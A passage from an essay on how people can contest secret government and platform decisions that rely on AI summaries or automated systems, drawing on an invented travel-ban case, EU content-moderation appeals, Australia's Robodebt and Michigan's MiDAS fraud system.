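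The main argument for the rule is that the agency can do something about the secrecy and Nadia can't. It can ask a foreign service for permission to disclose, look for evidence it is willing to show, or wait until its operation against Yusuf is over. If the agency loses nothing by keeping the evidence secret, it has little reason to try. Software also makes accusations easier to produce. An analyst might read a few families' chats in a week, while a model could summarise thousands overnight, and nobody could answer the summaries that stayed secret.

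An agency may also lose less by giving up an AI conclusion than by giving up an informer's report, which may be the only evidence. Before withdrawing the summary about Nadia, the agency could have an interpreter read the chat, and would find that it loses nothing by withdrawing the summary. If the only secret is a company's model, the agency can use a different model or decide without one.

The security objection is that some of the people who benefit will be dangerous. In the earlier invented screening example, a flagged person had about an 8% chance of being a real threat. If an agency lifts the bans on 100 such people because it cannot give them usable summaries, it frees about 92 innocent people and eight threats, one of whom could bring down an aircraft. A careful group could also exploit the rule by talking only on channels that the agency will not admit to reading. And if the agency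 lifts a member's ban after an appeal, the group may guess that the agency had evidence it was unwilling to disclose.

This objection is serious when the ban itself prevents the attack, as it would for a bomber who needs to be on the plane. It is weaker in Nadia's case, because the agency fears she will carry money to a militant group, and customs officers can look for money.

### Milder measures, expiry dates and a second source

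An agency can often reduce the danger without keeping the full restriction. It could let Nadia fly after a thorough search, or make her book in advance so that officers have time to prepare. These measures are less reliable than a ban, and they would still burden Nadia on every trip because of an accusation she has not heard, but they would let her visit her aunt.

A ban could also lapse after 90 days unless the agency had found something it was willing to disclose. The 90 days would give the agency time to finish an operation. Renewal should require new evidence. Otherwise, the agency could make a temporary ban permanent by running the same model on the same chat every three months. Regular review alone does not prevent this, since Brar stayed on Canada's list for years despite reviews every 90 days.

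The agency might instead keep the ban if an independent source supported it. In the screening example, the system flagged 90 real threats and about 1,000 innocent people. Suppose a separate source picks out 90% of the real threats and 5% of the innocent people. If the agency bans only people whom both the system and the separate source identify, it bans 81 real threats and about 50 innocent people, so a banned person has about a 62% chance of being a threat.

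Suppose the second source is another model that reads the same mislabelled chats and repeats 90% of the first model's mistakes. The agency would ban 81 real threats and 900 innocent people, so the chance that a banned person is a real threat would still be about 8%. Corroboration therefore helps only if someone checks where the second source got its information. Even with an independent source, the agency would let nine real threats go, and the 50 innocent people it banned still couldn't answer the accusation.

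### When platforms withhold the evidence

A rule of this kind already operates in disputes with social media companies. The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge an account ban or a post's removal before an independent dispute body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, asks the platform for the disputed material, which for a banned account is the last post that supposedly broke the rules. If the platform does not send it within 30 days, the body may make a default decision in the user's favour. If a user complains that a platform left a harmful post online, reviewers may instead follow the user's link and judge the post themselves.

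Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions made between April 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 7,378 (72%) were defaults, made without the reviewers seeing the material. Reviewers saw the material in the other 2,907 and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. More than 5,000 disputes over banned accounts were eligible for review, but by the end of March the platforms had sent enough material to decide fewer than 150. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had sent enough in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases.

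Winning a default decision often has no practical effect, because Appeals Centre Europe's decisions do not bind the platforms. It sent them more than 1,000 decisions on posts that three campaign groups had complained about. It sided with the groups in about two-thirds of these, but knew of only a handful that the platforms had implemented. A platform therefore loses very little by withholding a post. In the American removal court, by contrast, the government's case normally ends if the judge rejects its revised summary.

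Making defaults binding would also have drawbacks. When reviewers did see the post behind a ban, they agreed with the platform about 65% of the time. If the withheld cases were similar, binding defaults would restore nearly two properly banned accounts for every wrongly banned one. The withheld cases may differ, though, since platforms might send the posts that support their decisions and hold back the rest. A default can also hurt a third person, the author of a disputed post. About 1,100 defaults concerned posts that platforms had left up. If those defaults had been binding, platforms would have had to remove the posts even though no independent reviewer had read them.

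Platforms have reasons for withholding material, some better than others. In 2025 YouTube had sent nothing to Appeals Centre Europe, the Dublin body, saying it had not set up "the privacy safeguards necessary" for sharing users' data, as Black Belt News Network reported. They later signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube sent its first posts. But according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), the body asked Google, YouTube's owner, for more than 850 items in the year to September 2026 and received two. It received 43,000 disputes that year and overturned 74% of the decisions it could properly review.

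According to Ströbele Romero's *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (2026), Meta has promised the European Commission that users who contest a moderation decision will be able to explain themselves in a text box and attach up to three files. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored monitors online censorship, asks who will check those files and how much of the checking Meta will automate. A user who does not know which post caused the ban will have trouble choosing what to attach.

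### The records an appeal needs

In some disputes over bans, platforms told the Dublin body that they could not find the post, although the user had supplied all the details that the platforms had agreed were necessary. An intelligence agency could lose the evidence in the same way. Someone contesting the decision about Nadia would need seven records:

| Record | What becomes impossible without it |
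|---|---|
| Source: the messages as the agency intercepted them | Showing from the agency's own evidence that Omar wrote the sentence |
| Input: the version of the chat that the model received | Telling whether the labels went wrong before the model read them or the model misread good labels |
| Model version | Repeating the original run, since a newer model might summarise the chat correctly |
| Instructions | Finding out whether the agency told the model to list suspicious remarks and leave out denials |
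| Output | Comparing what the official read with what the family wrote |
| Threshold | Checking whether a score of 71 was high enough on the day of the decision |
| The official's use of the output | Deciding whether the AI's conclusion was decisive |

Without the last record, a judge could not apply the disclose-or-withdraw rule, because the official could say he had relied mainly on other evidence and nobody could contradict him. A useful log would show which documents he opened, how long he spent on each, and the reasons he wrote at the time.

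The agency should keep these records until any appeal is over. The D.C. Circuit took nearly four years to rule on Khalid's listing, so a fixed period of three years, like the one in Colorado's new law, would have run out first. Keeping the records longer would also intrude on the privacy of relatives who did nothing wrong, because their messages would be stored too. The agency could lock the files so that only a court, an inspector or the person's advocate could open them.

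A court should presume that any missing record would have helped the person judged, because otherwise an agency would do best by keeping no records. The presumption is harsh when a disk fails through nobody's fault, but only the agency can make backups.

### How Robodebt survived its defeats

Good records and a successful appeal may still not help the next person. Until 2020 the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to claim back welfare payments. It used simple arithmetic and no machine learning, taking a person's yearly income from tax records, spreading it evenly over the year and comparing the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

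Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She reported everything correctly and owes nothing. But averaging her income over the whole year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, which makes it look as if she hid earnings while on benefits.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that raising debts by averaging income was unlawful. He ruled the same way four more times that year. The hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish the decisions, according to The Canberra Times. An appeal by the government would have made the cases public, but it did not appeal and went on averaging. A later public inquiry counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that averaged debts were accurate. In another 114, the tribunal accepted averaging without considering the law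 that might have forbidden it.

Outside lawyers advised in August 2018 that averaging was not permissible, but their advice stayed in draft, officials did not act on it, and the scheme continued until mid-2020. The inquiry found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by the start of 2017. About 930,000 of the scheme's 1.15 million reviews, or four in five, came after that, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023).

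Repairing the damage has taken even longer. Lawyers filed a class action in November 2019, and a year later the government agreed to repay A$751 million plus A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. The lawyers later challenged that settlement because it didn't reflect what the inquiry had since uncovered. In June 2026 a court approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, according to SBS. That averages A$3,800 each. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* explains that claimants can take a fixed payment, expected by March 2027, or have their losses assessed individually. The first individually assessed payments should arrive in mid-2028, more than eleven years after Carney's first ruling.

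These people had far more information than Nadia. They knew how much they supposedly owed, and many could check it against their payslips. The error survived because each successful appeal stayed private and the department treated it as one person's case. A closed judgment that cleared Nadia would have the same weakness, since no other traveller would learn that the software mislabels quoted messages.

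The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, recommended that officials look for tribunal decisions that raise significant legal issues and bring them to senior staff, and that the new tribunal publish such decisions. It also recommended that independent experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle. In March 2026, Kate Chaney (2026), a member of parliament, was still calling for a law to govern automated decisions.

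### The people who had not appealed

Michigan went back to people who had not complained. Its unemployment agency used a computer system, MiDAS, to detect fraud, and the state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked the system's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan. MiDAS produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases between October 2013 and August 2015. An initial state review found that 93% were wrong, as reported in Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017).

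The agency also reviewed more than 62,000 cases in which people had not appealed a fraud penalty. It reversed about 44,000 of them and refunded $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). Treating the lack of an appeal as an admission of fraud would have been wrong in about seven out of ten cases.

Compensation for the harm took much longer than the refunds. The Michigan Attorney General (2022) settled a 2015 lawsuit for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval 15 months later. Michigan Public (2022) reported that not everyone the system had wrongly accused qualified for a payment.

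An agency that discovered the labelling fault in Nadia's file could reopen the other cases in a similar way:

1. Find every chat that the faulty software processed.
2. Correct the labels and produce new summaries.
3. Trace every report and decision that used a summary which has now changed.
4. Send corrections to everyone who received the old version, and make them confirm that they have replaced it.
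5. Have an official decide the affected cases again, without waiting for anyone to apply.

Tracing the reports is probably the hardest step. By then another analyst may have written a report on Yusuf's network that calls Nadia a courier, and a foreign government may have refused her a visa because of it. Correcting the chat changes neither the report nor the refusal. Ibrahim's troubles also continued after the government took her off the No Fly List. Each new record should identify the records it came from, so that the agency can send corrections wherever the error has spread. A foreign government may ignore the correction, but the agency can at least record that it sent one.

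### Paying for it

Agencies also need staff to look for errors that no appeal has exposed. If a fresh reading of one person's original evidence takes four hours, reviewing the roughly 9,000 records on the US watchlist that concern citizens and permanent residents would take 36,000 hours a year, or about 20 full-time employees. Reviewing all 1.8 million records each year would take about 4,000 employees.

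The government could review the smaller group every year and take random samples of the rest. If reviewers found that 40 of 400 randomly chosen files were wrong, it could publish an error rate of about 10%, give or take three percentage points, without revealing anything about any individual. The true rate would be higher, because reviewers would miss mistakes that don't show in the file, like Karim's.

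More appeals also mean longer waits. The Dublin body took 65 days on average to reach the decisions in its May 2026 report, and has since more than doubled its review team to deal with demand. Organisations can generate much of that demand. One submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments posted around a single football match, and reviewers agreed with all 20 they had checked. But a militant group could flood a security agency with appeals to waste its analysts' time, or to see which bans it lifted. Allowing one appeal for each decision, with another only if new evidence appears, would limit this without turning away people like Nadia.

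The loss of intelligence is harder to estimate. Withdrawing a conclusion protects the source, but foreign services may share less if they expect that the recipient can't act on what they send. Officials may also write down fewer of their reasons if they know an advocate may later read them, so the law has to make written reasons a condition of the ban.

Even where a court lets a short ban stand, the agency could be required to pay compensation for secrecy. It might owe a fixed sum for each day it restricted someone without giving her a usable summary, unless it later proved the accusation in a hearing where she could answer it. Some of the money would go to guilty people. But the payment would reveal nothing about the evidence, and Nadia could collect it without showing anyone the message that incriminates her brother.
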